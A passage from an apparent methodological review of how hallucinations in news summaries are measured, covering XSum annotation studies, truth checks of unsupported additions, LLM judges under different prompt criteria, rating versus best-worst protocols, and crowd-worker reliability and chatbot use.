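| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| Transformer | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| Transformer with BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

More than 70% of each program's summaries contained unsupported content, most of it additions. These figures are cautious because a summary counted only if all three annotators gave the same label to at least one of its words. By that rule, about 1,530 of the programs' 2,000 summaries (77%) had unsupported content. But the researchers sent 1,869 summaries (93%) to the truth check because each had at least one marked passage. In the other 340 or so, presumably only one or two annotators objected, or they marked different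 words.

### How many additions were true

In the truth check, three annotators again judged each summary, this time with access to the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary passed if they found evidence for everything in it and nothing in it contradicted the article. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.9. The researchers left out the journalists' summaries because they presumed these were true.

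Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the unsupported additions were erroneous. This fits the results across the four programs, where the annotators unanimously judged only about 6% of the summaries with additions to be true. The paper also reports that 6.6% of the hallucinations from the program with BERT were true, but its full results show that this is a percentage of all 500 summaries. Since 64.1% of that program's summaries had additions, about 10% of those were true, and slightly less than 90% were erroneous.

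The 90% is also a share of summaries rather than of individual additions, so a summary that adds the correct year and a wrong first name counts as false. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) instead labelled each name, place, date and number in 800 XSum summaries by BART. Of the 2,838 items, 67.7% were supported, 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were false additions and 1.9% were contradicting errors. Just over half of the additions were true, even though the labellers counted an addition as false when they could find nothing about it online.

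BART was a better program than the four earlier ones, but the studies also counted different things, which explains part of the difference. If each addition in a summary has an even chance of being true, two additions will both be true only a quarter of the time, and three will all be true one time in eight. Counting names and numbers also leaves out invented events and wrong verbs, which annotators in the earlier study could mark.

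### What programs learn from the references

The 76.9% for the journalists' summaries is about twice the share of Gigaword headlines that need new facts. A program that imitated these summaries perfectly would put unsupported content into about three-quarters of its own, and the four programs did so in 73% to 79% of theirs. They learned that a BBC summary often contains a first name, job title or year that the source text lacks, but they had no reliable way to find the right one. But contradicting errors were at least twice as common in the programs' summaries as in the journalists', so imitation can't account for most of them.

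Many of these additions probably result from how XSum was built. News articles often give a person's full name and position in the first sentence and only the surname afterwards. XSum uses that first sentence as the summary and removes it from the source text. In one example from Cao, Dong and Cheung, the source text refers to "Mr Juncker", and BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The removed sentence may well have contained the same title and first name.

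To test how unsupported content in reference summaries affects a model trained on them, Cao, Dong and Cheung separated about 150,000 training pairs whose summary contained a name, number or similar item missing from the source text from about 50,000 clean pairs. They then trained BART on sets of 50,000 pairs, with a growing share from the first group. As that share rose, their automatic detector found fewer factually correct items in BART's summaries, but the ROUGE score went up, probably because the test references contain the same sort of additions.

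Matsumaru and colleagues could compare ROUGE only with copying, but Maynez and colleagues had human judgements of support. Those judgements had a correlation of 0.197 with ROUGE-1 and 0.431 with the scores of a classifier trained on general entailment data. When the researchers used the classifier to pick one of the four programs' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were fully supported, compared with 26.9% for the best single program.

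Marked words are also useful for training error detectors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors on 2,000 of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. A detector trained only on whether each summary contained an error reached 65.6% accuracy, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Another detector, which was trained on the marked words and classified each grammatical link in the summary separately (such as a verb and its subject), reached 78.7%.

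Goyal and Durrett then ran the better detector on the XSum training references and ignored the words it flagged:

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *m*ₜ is 0 for a flagged word and 1 otherwise. This resembles the single-word version of loss truncation, except that a detector chooses which words to skip, regardless of how improbable they are. Seven crowd workers judged each program's summaries of 50 articles. On average, 46.5% of them called a summary from the new method correct, compared with 39.1% for loss truncation and 37.4% for standard training. With 50 articles, each average has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The workers' instructions also stated that "most of the claims will be at least mildly incorrect", which may have lowered all three scores.

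### Two ways to fail

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write support and correctness as two formulas. They apply them to answers and short reference answers, but the formulas work equally well for a headline *H* and a source text *S*:

*u*(*H*, *S*) = 1 if *S* ⊭ *c* for at least one claim *c* in *H*, and 0 otherwise

*f*(*H*, *S*) = 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *H*, *S* ⊨ ¬*c* or *c* is checkable and false, and 0 otherwise

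⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not". A 1 marks a failure here, so *u* is 1 minus the support score defined at the start. A claim is checkable if it gives a specific detail, such as a name, date or number.

The invented headline "Country's largest port lays off 1,970 dockworkers" could accompany an article that reports the layoffs correctly. The headline would then be true only if the port is the country's largest.

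| Size given in the article | Real size | Fails on support (*u*) | Fails on correctness (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Largest | 0 | 0 |
| None | Largest | 1 | 0 |
| None | Second-largest | 1 | 1 |
| Largest | Second-largest | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the size is a true addition. In the last row, the headline faithfully repeats the reporter's mistake. Valjakka and colleagues don't discuss that case because they treat the reference as reliable, and their formula for correctness relies on the same assumption. If the article called the port the second-largest, the headline would contradict it and be judged both unfaithful and incorrect, even if the port really was the largest.

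### Should true additions count as errors?

Cao, Dong and Cheung argue that true additions can make a summary better. A reader who doesn't know who Juncker is will understand the summary more easily if it includes his job title. In another example, a dog walker found an abandoned chameleon in a park, and BART added that the park was in Cardiff. The source text names only the park, but Cardiff is correct. Maynez and colleagues also accept true additions that improve a summary, and compare them to the background that a good sports reporter puts into a match report.

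Readers can't tell a true addition from a false one. BART also generated a summary that placed a siege in Sydney at "the Waverley cafe". The source text doesn't name the cafe, which was the Lindt Cafe. "Waverley" looks just as plausible as "Cardiff", and BART's additions were false almost as often as they were true.

Cao, Dong and Cheung try to detect false additions automatically by comparing an item's probability given only the rest of the summary with its probability when a model also has the article. The article about the chameleon mentions RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh branch of an animal charity, which makes Cardiff a better guess. On average, true additions had a probability of 0.60 given the article, and false ones 0.13. A classifier that used both probabilities and whether the item appears in the article correctly judged the truth of 91% of items, compared with 81% for a rule that treats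 every item missing from the article as false. But in a harder test with three categories, about four in ten of the items that the classifier labelled as true additions belonged in another category, so it is not reliable enough for an editor to publish the additions unchecked.

Even true additions are open to objection, because the publisher appears to vouch for anything the program adds to its article. Facts the program has learned can also go out of date. Cao, Dong and Cheung found that BART had probably learned many of its true additions from other articles in XSum. Juncker left office in 2019, so a program that learned his title from those articles would get it wrong in a later story.

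Supporters of keeping true additions can argue that deleting them removes useful information. Crowd workers corrected machine-written XSum summaries for DeFacto, a dataset from *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022). One summary reported that the BBC denied faking a scene of an iguana and snakes in "Planet Earth II". The source text describes the programme but doesn't name it, so the worker deleted the name, though it was correct and many readers would have wanted it. Still, when nobody checks an alert before it appears, occasionally losing a correct name seems better than publishing a wrong one.

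Which kinds of unsupported content count as errors can change which model looks best. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels additions "benign" if readers would accept them, for instance because they are common knowledge, disputed cases "questionable", and clear errors "unwanted". When only unwanted content counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten language models, with errors in 49% of its summaries. When all three labels counted, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. GPT-4o fell from first place to second, behind the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These rates are far higher than usual because the researchers selected texts whose summaries automatic detectors disagreed about.

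### Changing the criterion in a judge's prompt

An LLM judge should apply the criterion in its prompt. Valjakka and colleagues had three small language models answer 300 questions each. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. Under one prompt, the judges had to flag any claim that the reference answer didn't support, without using outside knowledge. Under another, they had to flag only contradictions and specific false claims, with the explanation that a missing fact is not a contradicted one.

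| Judge | Answers judged | Flagged under the support prompt | Flagged under the correctness prompt | Flagged by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | All 900 | 641 | 393 | 401 |
| GPT-5.4 | 300 by Mistral-7B | 297 | 176 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 300 by Mistral-7B | 163 | 157 | 153 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of Mistral-7B's answers under one criterion and 59% under the other. To check whether the prompts' wording caused this difference, the researchers also gave GPT-5-mini a more detailed support prompt and a shorter correctness prompt. The more detailed support prompt worked no better than the original, and the shorter correctness prompt worked about as well as the longer one.

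Valjakka and colleagues count the extra flags as errors because they wanted labels for correctness. But GPT-5.4 may have followed the support prompt literally. The reference answers are short, and almost any full sentence adds something to them. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed its labels, which suggests that it judged truth even when the prompt asked for support. The researchers didn't collect human labels for support, which they would need to find out which judge followed the support prompt better.

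The effect is probably smaller for headlines, because an article contains far more information than a short reference answer, so there is less for the output to add. The researchers also acknowledge that it is often right to judge summaries by whether the source supports them. Their result concerns questions whose correct answers may include information missing from the reference.

### Errors that people miss or dispute

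The crowd workers who built DeFacto had passed a qualification test and earned about $12 an hour. For each summary, they decided whether it contained an unsupported addition or a contradicting error, explained why, and corrected it. They found additions in 58.8% of 2,561 summaries and contradicting errors in 22.0%. To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues had three workers judge each of 100 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether a summary contained any error, 0.56 for additions, and only 0.19 for contradicting errors.

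If these 100 summaries had the same error rates as the whole dataset, two workers agreed about additions 78% of the time and about contradicting errors 72% of the time. Under the same assumption, a second worker would confirm 82% of reported additions but only 37% of reported contradicting errors.

Contradicting errors are probably harder to notice because they reuse the article's own words, as the false sentence about Prince George does. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a paper on ambiguity in entailment judgements, credits Jiang and de Marneffe with a similar observation, that some annotators accept a statement because its wording resembles the text. Workers can also notice the same error but disagree about its type, as they easily might with the phrase about Khan. Such disagreement lowers alpha for each type but not for the yes-or-no question.

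Specialists also disagree about which passages are errors. Goyal and Durrett both marked the same 50 summaries and agreed on which passages were errors 74% of the time. When both marked a passage, they chose the same error category 84% of the time.

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) compared how well crowd workers agreed when judging two kinds of summary. Workers in a pilot study had disagreed about nonsense such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3", so the researchers first had five workers per sentence filter out the meaningless ones. Workers then judged whether the article supported each of the 200 remaining sentences from each program. The researchers measured agreement as the average percentage of workers who chose the majority answer.

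This measure is always at least 60%, since a majority of five workers is at least three. The last column of the table shows what it would be if five workers ignored the sentence and answered "supported" at random, at the same rate as the real workers.

| Dataset | Program | "Supported" answers (%) | Workers in the majority (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 70.1 | 77.3 | 74.6 |
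| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 68.3 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Bottom-up | 64.2 | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BertSum | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 40.3 | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| XSum | Convolutional network | 39.0 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| XSum | BertSum | 60.5 | 70.0 | 70.4 |

Durmus and colleagues conclude from the lower agreement on XSum that people find errors harder to catch in more abstractive summaries. They may be right, but chance explains much of the gap in agreement. If five workers judged support, as in the first step, agreement was no better than chance on XSum and at most about four points above chance on CNN/DailyMail. Maynez and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of about 0.7 on XSum, so people can do the task, but it seems to require training.

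### A green jacket

Some disagreements remain even when everyone reads carefully. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and he collected his sixth in 1986. According to a language model's summary, he won the Masters Tournament six times.

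Suppose that Priya and Tom both judge this sentence. Priya knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so she takes the sixth jacket to mean a sixth win and answers "supported". Tom doesn't know this, so he finds no mention of six Masters wins and answers "unsupported". Both have applied the definition of entailment correctly, because it allows readers to use ordinary knowledge and doesn't specify whose.

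Adding workers makes the label more stable, but the label still mostly reflects how many golf fans took part. If three in ten workers know about the jacket, a group of three will accept the sentence by majority vote 22% of the time, and a group of nine will accept it 10% of the time.

According to *From Disagreement to Understanding*, some annotators treat small, plausible additions as implied by the text, while others reject them. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the office of US president without connecting them. They count "President Obama" in a summary of it as unsupported, but many workers would accept it.

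Ding and colleagues therefore created a separate class for sentences that the article supports only in combination with outside knowledge, which doesn't include knowledge of the language. This distinction is still open to some argument, since a golf fan might regard "green jacket" as just another term for a Masters title. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 summary sentences this way and had to cite a web page for any outside fact they relied on. They put about 9% of the sentences in the new class, compared with 15% that they judged false or without any support.

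A sentence can also have two meanings. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, discuss a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports the summary if Brexit is read as a separate event, but not if it is read as something Trump commented on. Koupaee and colleagues propose finding such summaries first and judging support only for the rest. In Ding and colleagues' data, less than 1% of sentences were ambiguous in this way, so missing background knowledge was a much more common source of doubt.

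A vague category for doubtful cases doesn't help annotators agree much. In FaithBench, the annotators discussed their disagreements after a first round in which alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Afterwards, alpha was 0.75 for the clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries, but 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third class and benign additions counted as consistent. Ding and colleagues found that FaithBench's annotators had all accepted a summary that gave the year of a Booker Prize shortlist as 2014. The article mentions only that it was the prize's 46th year, so a reader has to know or look up when the prize began.

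The reported error rate can depend more on how researchers treat doubtful sentences than on the clear errors. Ding and colleagues labelled 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, as unfaithful. Another 16% depended on outside knowledge or had more than one meaning. The error rate would be 6% if a judge accepted all of these doubtful sentences and 22% if the judge rejected them all.

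## Rating scales compared with rankings

People who disagree about whether a summary is supported may still agree that it is better supported than another. Researchers who only want to know which program makes fewer errors can therefore ask workers to compare summaries instead of rating each one. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tested both methods in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Comparisons gave much more stable results on CNN/DailyMail, where the programs were about equally good, but an ordinary rating scale did about as well on XSum.

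The researchers took 100 articles from each dataset and summarised each article with BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BertSum, four programs built on pretrained language models. They divided the articles into blocks of five, so each block contained 20 summaries, and three workers judged each block. No worker could do more than two blocks. The researchers recruited 350 Mechanical Turk workers from five English-speaking countries, each with at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. A block paid $5 and usually took about 20 minutes, which comes to $15 an hour.

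### One set of summaries, four protocols

Workers judged how factually consistent each summary was with the article, so the question concerned support rather than truth. Suppose that a worker reads the invented story about the port authority that laid off 1,970 dockworkers on Monday after grain shipments fell by a third. The worker might judge four summaries like this:

| Summary | 5-point scale | 10-point scale | Best-worst scaling |
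|---|---|---|---|
| The port laid off 1,970 dockworkers after grain shipments fell. | 5 | 10 | Best |
| The port laid off 1,970 dockworkers on Monday. | 5 | 10 | – |
| The port laid off 1,970 dockworkers after union talks failed. | 3 | 6 | – |
| The port hired 1,970 dockworkers on Monday. | 1 | 1 | Worst |

The 5-point Likert scale, a common format, runs from "very poor" through "barely acceptable" to "very good". The 10-point scale lets raters mark smaller differences.

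In best-worst scaling, the worker picks only the most and least consistent of four summaries. These two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, because the best summary ranks above the other three and the worst also ranks below the middle two. The order of the middle two remains unknown.

The worker has to pick even when summaries are tied. The first two summaries in the table are both fully supported, but only one can be "best". Tang and colleagues required workers to choose even if all four summaries were equally good or equally bad.

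In the fourth protocol, which Tang and colleagues devised, the worker picks the best and worst summaries and then scores the gap between them from 1 to 3. In this example, the gap would be 3. If all four summaries were supported, the worker could score the gap as 1, and the forced choice would then count for less. The final ranking uses a weighted sum, but the paper doesn't give the weights.

### Agreement on summaries and on systems

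Tang and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well workers agree about individual summaries, and split-half reliability to measure how stable the comparison between programs is. To calculate split-half reliability, researchers divide the judgements into two independent groups, work out each program's average score in each group, and correlate the two sets of averages. Tang and colleagues multiply both measures by 100, so 100 means perfect reliability.

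| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point scale | 4.43 | 45.61 | 22.02 | 92.77 |
| 10-point scale | 12.87 | 51.36 | 29.51 | 94.85 |
| Best-worst scaling | 15.82 | 87.65 | 24.77 | 90.31 |
| Best-worst scaling with gap score | 29.31 | 92.48 | 30.62 | 92.98 |

On CNN/DailyMail, workers using the 5-point scale agreed about individual summaries hardly more than chance. Best-worst scaling did better, both on individual summaries and on comparisons between programs, and the gap score improved it further. On XSum, all four protocols gave stable comparisons between programs, and the 10-point scale was the most stable.

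The split-half correlations are less precise than they look, because each rests on only four programs. If the two groups' averages were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, and a single split would reach 0.88 by chance about 6% of the time. Tang and colleagues report no confidence intervals, although *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures, notes that methodological guidance recommends them.

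As further evidence for best-worst scaling, Tang and colleagues counted how many summaries workers judged differently. On CNN/DailyMail, workers disagreed on 75% of summaries with best-worst scaling, 88% with the 5-point scale and 96% with the 10-point scale. But best-worst scaling has only three possible outcomes for each summary (best, worst or neither), so workers agree by chance more often. Three workers picking at random would disagree on 84% of summaries, only about nine points more than the real workers did.

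### Why similar summaries defeat a scale

The average ratings on CNN/DailyMail were almost the same for all four programs. The paper also reports means and standard deviations for best-worst scaling, though not how it turned picks into scores. The numbers fit a system that gives 5 points for "best", 2 for "worst" and 3 for neither. If that is right, workers picked the programs this often:

| Program | CNN/DailyMail: rating out of 5 | Best (%) | Worst (%) | XSum: rating out of 5 | Best (%) | Worst (%) |
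|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.02 | 36 | 13 | 3.43 | 38 | 19 |
| PEGASUS | 3.89 | 27 | 31 | 3.35 | 20 | 15 |
| ProphetNet | 3.86 | 19 | 29 | 3.29 | 28 | 21 |
| BertSum | 3.86 | 18 | 27 | 2.79 | 14 | 45 |

The reconstruction is probably correct, because each column of picks adds up to 100% without being forced to.

On CNN/DailyMail, the highest and lowest average ratings differ by only 0.16, about the same as the lead of Kang and Hashimoto's headline generator over journalists. Single ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. A rough formula shows what this does to split-half reliability:

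reliability ≈ *V* / (*V* + *σ*² / *n*)

Here *V* is the variance of the programs' true averages, *σ*² is the variance of single ratings, and *n* is the number of ratings per program in each half, about 150. The spread of the CNN/DailyMail averages, after allowing for chance, suggests a *V* of about 0.002. With *σ*² at about 1, the formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.2. On XSum, *V* is about 0.08 and *σ*² about 1.8, which gives 0.87. Workers were less consistent in absolute terms on XSum, but reliability was higher because the programs differed much more.

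The measured reliabilities, 0.46 and 0.93, are both higher than this estimate, probably because each worker rated all four programs' summaries of the same articles. A lenient worker then raises all four averages together, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Differences in leniency still make it harder for workers to agree on individual summaries. For each pair of workers on a block, Tang and colleagues compared the ranges of ratings they used. If one worker's ratings run from 2 to 4 and another's from 3 to 5, the ranges share the stretch from 3 to 4, which is one of the three points between 2 and 5, an overlap of 33%. The average overlap on the 5-point scale was 67% on CNN/DailyMail and 88% on XSum, perhaps because XSum's clear failures led workers to use more of the scale. A worker's leniency doesn't affect best-worst scaling, because workers only compare the summaries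 with one another.

Best-worst scaling also made BART's lead on CNN/DailyMail much clearer. BART's average rating was 0.13 above PEGASUS's, about one and a half standard errors if the ratings were independent. In best-worst scaling, its lead was more than three standard errors. Tang and colleagues suggest that best-worst scaling made workers look for a difference between two close summaries when they could otherwise have given both a 5.

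On XSum, the high split-half correlation of 0.93 comes mostly from BertSum, which was clearly the worst of the four programs. The other three programs' ratings are within 0.14 of one another, a difference that chance could explain, and PEGASUS and ProphetNet swap places between the 5-point and 10-point scales. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that workers could put all four programs in order.

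Rankings are not always more reliable than ratings. Steen and Markert, whose design Tang and colleagues followed, found that ranking was more reliable for judging a summary's coherence but less reliable for judging whether it repeated itself. *Counting on Consensus* notes that studies in which people choose between two outputs have also produced inconsistent answers under common setups.

### The same workers a week later

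Workers might disagree only because they have different standards, so Tang and colleagues tested whether individual workers were consistent. A week after some workers had finished, they were asked, without advance notice, to repeat their work. Forty-three workers redid 860 annotations, and their ratings on the 5-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average.

That is a large change. Ratings redrawn at random from the same overall spread would have changed by an average of about 1.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.5 on XSum, so the workers' second ratings were only weakly related to their first. The actual average change was also almost six times the gap between the best and worst programs on CNN/DailyMail. The paper doesn't report a comparable figure for best-worst scaling, so it's unclear whether workers would have repeated their picks more consistently.

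A comparison between programs can be stable even when single ratings are this unreliable. For example, if two programs' summaries deserve average ratings of 4.2 and 3.8, and single ratings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, a worker who rates one summary from each will give the worse program the higher rating about 39% of the time. With 300 independent ratings per program, as in this study, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.08, and the chance that the worse program gets the higher average is less than one in a million.

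Tang and colleagues regard system-level reliability as more important because researchers usually want to know which program is best. This is reasonable for comparing programs. But someone who wants to train an error detector on the labels, or decide whether to publish a particular headline, needs individual judgements to be right, so an alpha of 0.04 or even 0.31 is a serious problem for them.

### What a stable ranking can hide

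A ranking doesn't show how many summaries are unsupported. Four programs with error rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% could finish in the same order as four with rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. In Tang and colleagues' study, BART's average in best-worst scaling was 3.59 on CNN/DailyMail and 3.57 on XSum, but its average on the 5-point scale fell from 4.02 to 3.43. Workers therefore thought its XSum summaries were considerably worse. Best-worst scaling didn't show this because the other programs did worse on XSum too.

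The 5-point average doesn't give an error rate, and neither did the average of Kang and Hashimoto's graded ratings. An editor who wants to know how often a program's headlines contain errors still needs a yes-or-no judgement of each headline.

A worker who has to choose the best of four fully supported summaries may judge them by something other than support, such as length or fluency. If most workers prefer the same style, their picks will be reliable but will reflect style instead of support. Some of BART's lead on CNN/DailyMail could have arisen this way. Tang and colleagues had no expert labels to check the picks against, so they could compare how repeatable each protocol's results were but not how accurate.

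Averaging also preserves any mistake that most workers make. Suppose one program makes obvious errors in 20% of its summaries, and another makes errors in 30% by rearranging the article's own words. If workers catch every obvious error but only a third of the rearrangements, they will flag 20% of the first program's summaries and 10% of the second's. Both halves of the crowd will prefer the worse program, and split-half reliability will be close to 1.

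### The search for reliable workers

Tang and colleagues chose workers mainly by their approval records, a common but weak filter. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's closure notice, the platform by default approved a task automatically if the client hadn't accepted or rejected it within 30 days. A high approval rate could therefore partly reflect clients who never checked the work.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested workers directly. They recruited 200 American Mechanical Turk workers with even better records, at least 99% approval over more than 1,000 tasks. They trained the workers to judge summaries on six yes-or-no questions, including whether all the information in the summary could be found in the article. The workers then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. The last document contained a highlighted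 instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, to catch workers who answered without reading.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Began the qualification test | 200 |
| Followed the highlighted instruction | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |

The endurance task consisted of ten sets of four summaries and took about an hour. Zhang and colleagues added every worker who finished it to their list. Of the 26 workers who had passed the qualification test, 14 stopped early or never began the endurance task, so the 6% who got through were not the only competent workers. Pay may have been a reason, since the endurance task paid $7.50 an hour, half of what Tang and colleagues offered, and the qualification test paid only $2 an hour.

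The researchers then gave the 12 workers a new task, which eight of them completed. For each of 120 summaries, they rated on a 5-point scale how much of its information appeared in a reference summary, and how much of the reference summary's information appeared in it. Alpha for the combined ratings was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 ordinary workers who did the same task.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve agreement among the ordinary workers' ratings. Removing workers who had answered too quickly or done too few sets made almost no difference. Combining workers in groups of five and using each group's median raised alpha to 0.188. MACE, which estimates workers' reliability from their answers, could raise it to 0.754, but only by discarding more than nine in ten workers, which left 12 of the 30 sets without ratings. Selecting workers beforehand gave good agreement on all 30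 sets.

The selected workers agreed closely with each other, but the study provides no evidence that they matched experts. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their ratings and those of experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. Eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that screens workers for researchers, had an agreement (alpha) of 0.513 and a correlation with experts of 0.08. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the intervals are far too wide to show that either group was useless.

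The experts were also an imperfect standard. When three researchers did the endurance task, which asked how well each summary captured the article's most important information, the highest kappa between any two of them was 0.268, compared with 0.55 between the two workers who agreed most. The final task also compared summaries with other summaries, which are much shorter than articles. Workers who do well on it might still miss a supporting sentence in a long news story, or fail to notice that there isn't one.

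GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts on the same sample. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models, human annotators and 165 crowd workers on texts from earlier research papers. On both easier and harder tasks, the models agreed with the human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with them less. This shows that untrained workers can be a poor standard for judging language models, but the tasks were not about summaries, so the size of the difference for headlines is unknown.

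### Workers who use language models

Since 2023, researchers have also had to ask whether crowd workers did the work themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a classifier that recognised machine-written text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, reduced use by about half. However, workers who had been asked not to use models wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

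The share of crowd workers who appear to use language models now depends heavily on the platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific, a platform for academic research, and 49 on Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for saying they had used a language model, for both copying survey text and pasting in text from elsewhere, or for pasting at least once for every open-ended question. Yet everyone had an approval rate above 98%. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

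These figures concern written answers, whereas workers who judge headlines mostly click on options. Xu and Malkin don't know how many participants used language models for the multiple-choice questions. Across the survey, only 67% of suspected language-model users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, so many suspected users probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading carefully. Such careless answers would be worse for a study of unsupported content than answers from a good model.

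Much lower figures come from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint that looked for surveys completed by software. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, its detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were so poor that the researchers suspect they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and that outsiders could not test the detector. The study looked for fully automated respondents, so it wasn't designed to count people who paste in a few answers from a chatbot.

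Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about machine-generated answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 suspected that some were machine-generated, mainly because of writing style and unusually fast work. Nine of the survey's 155 participants admitted to using generative AI to fill in some of it.

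Workers who use language models can also make agreement measures misleading. If three workers paste the same article and headline into the same chatbot, they will probably return the same verdict, including the same mistakes. Kappa, alpha and split-half reliability would all rise, although the three verdicts would in effect be one judgement. Tang and colleagues' study predates ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused its low alphas.

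Researchers can no longer repeat these studies on the original platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting completed tasks on September 30, 2026. Amazon gave no specific reason for closing it, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

### Missing details in published evaluations

Readers can take worker selection and protocol into account only if a paper describes them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts, such as summaries and dialogue. They looked for 20 details that another researcher would need to repeat or interpret a study, and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. The median paper reported seven of the 20, though they had expected most to report 15 or 16.

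Of these papers, 15% didn't report how many texts people had judged, and 23% didn't report how many people had judged them. Among papers that reported more than one judge, only 51% gave a measure of agreement. About half included the judges' guidelines. None had calculated in advance how large a sample it needed to detect a difference between programs. From that calculation, a researcher would have learned how hard it is to distinguish four programs within 0.16 points of one another.

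*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered far more papers by using a language model to extract the details. It collected 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model's answers matched the agreed labels about as well as two human annotators matched each other. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of tasks but the presence or absence of training for only 19%, and they released guidelines for 34%. Reporting was consistently less complete in studies that evaluated programs than in studies that built datasets.

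These percentages may be too favourable, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned annotation or human evaluation in the title or abstract. Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist for such details.

Mei and colleagues wrote a model paragraph about their own study to show that a paper can cover the essentials in one paragraph. It gives a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 for their multiple-choice questions, but their methods section gives 0.46 to 0.52.

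## Subtle errors in summaries by large language models

Large language models rarely write the garbled sentences that made earlier programs' errors easy to spot. Their errors are easy to miss because the prose is fluent and plausible. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three groups of people judge the same 96 summaries of short stories. Each group found errors that the other two missed, and the share of summaries each group rejected ranged from 36% to 68%.

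### Three protocols for the same summaries

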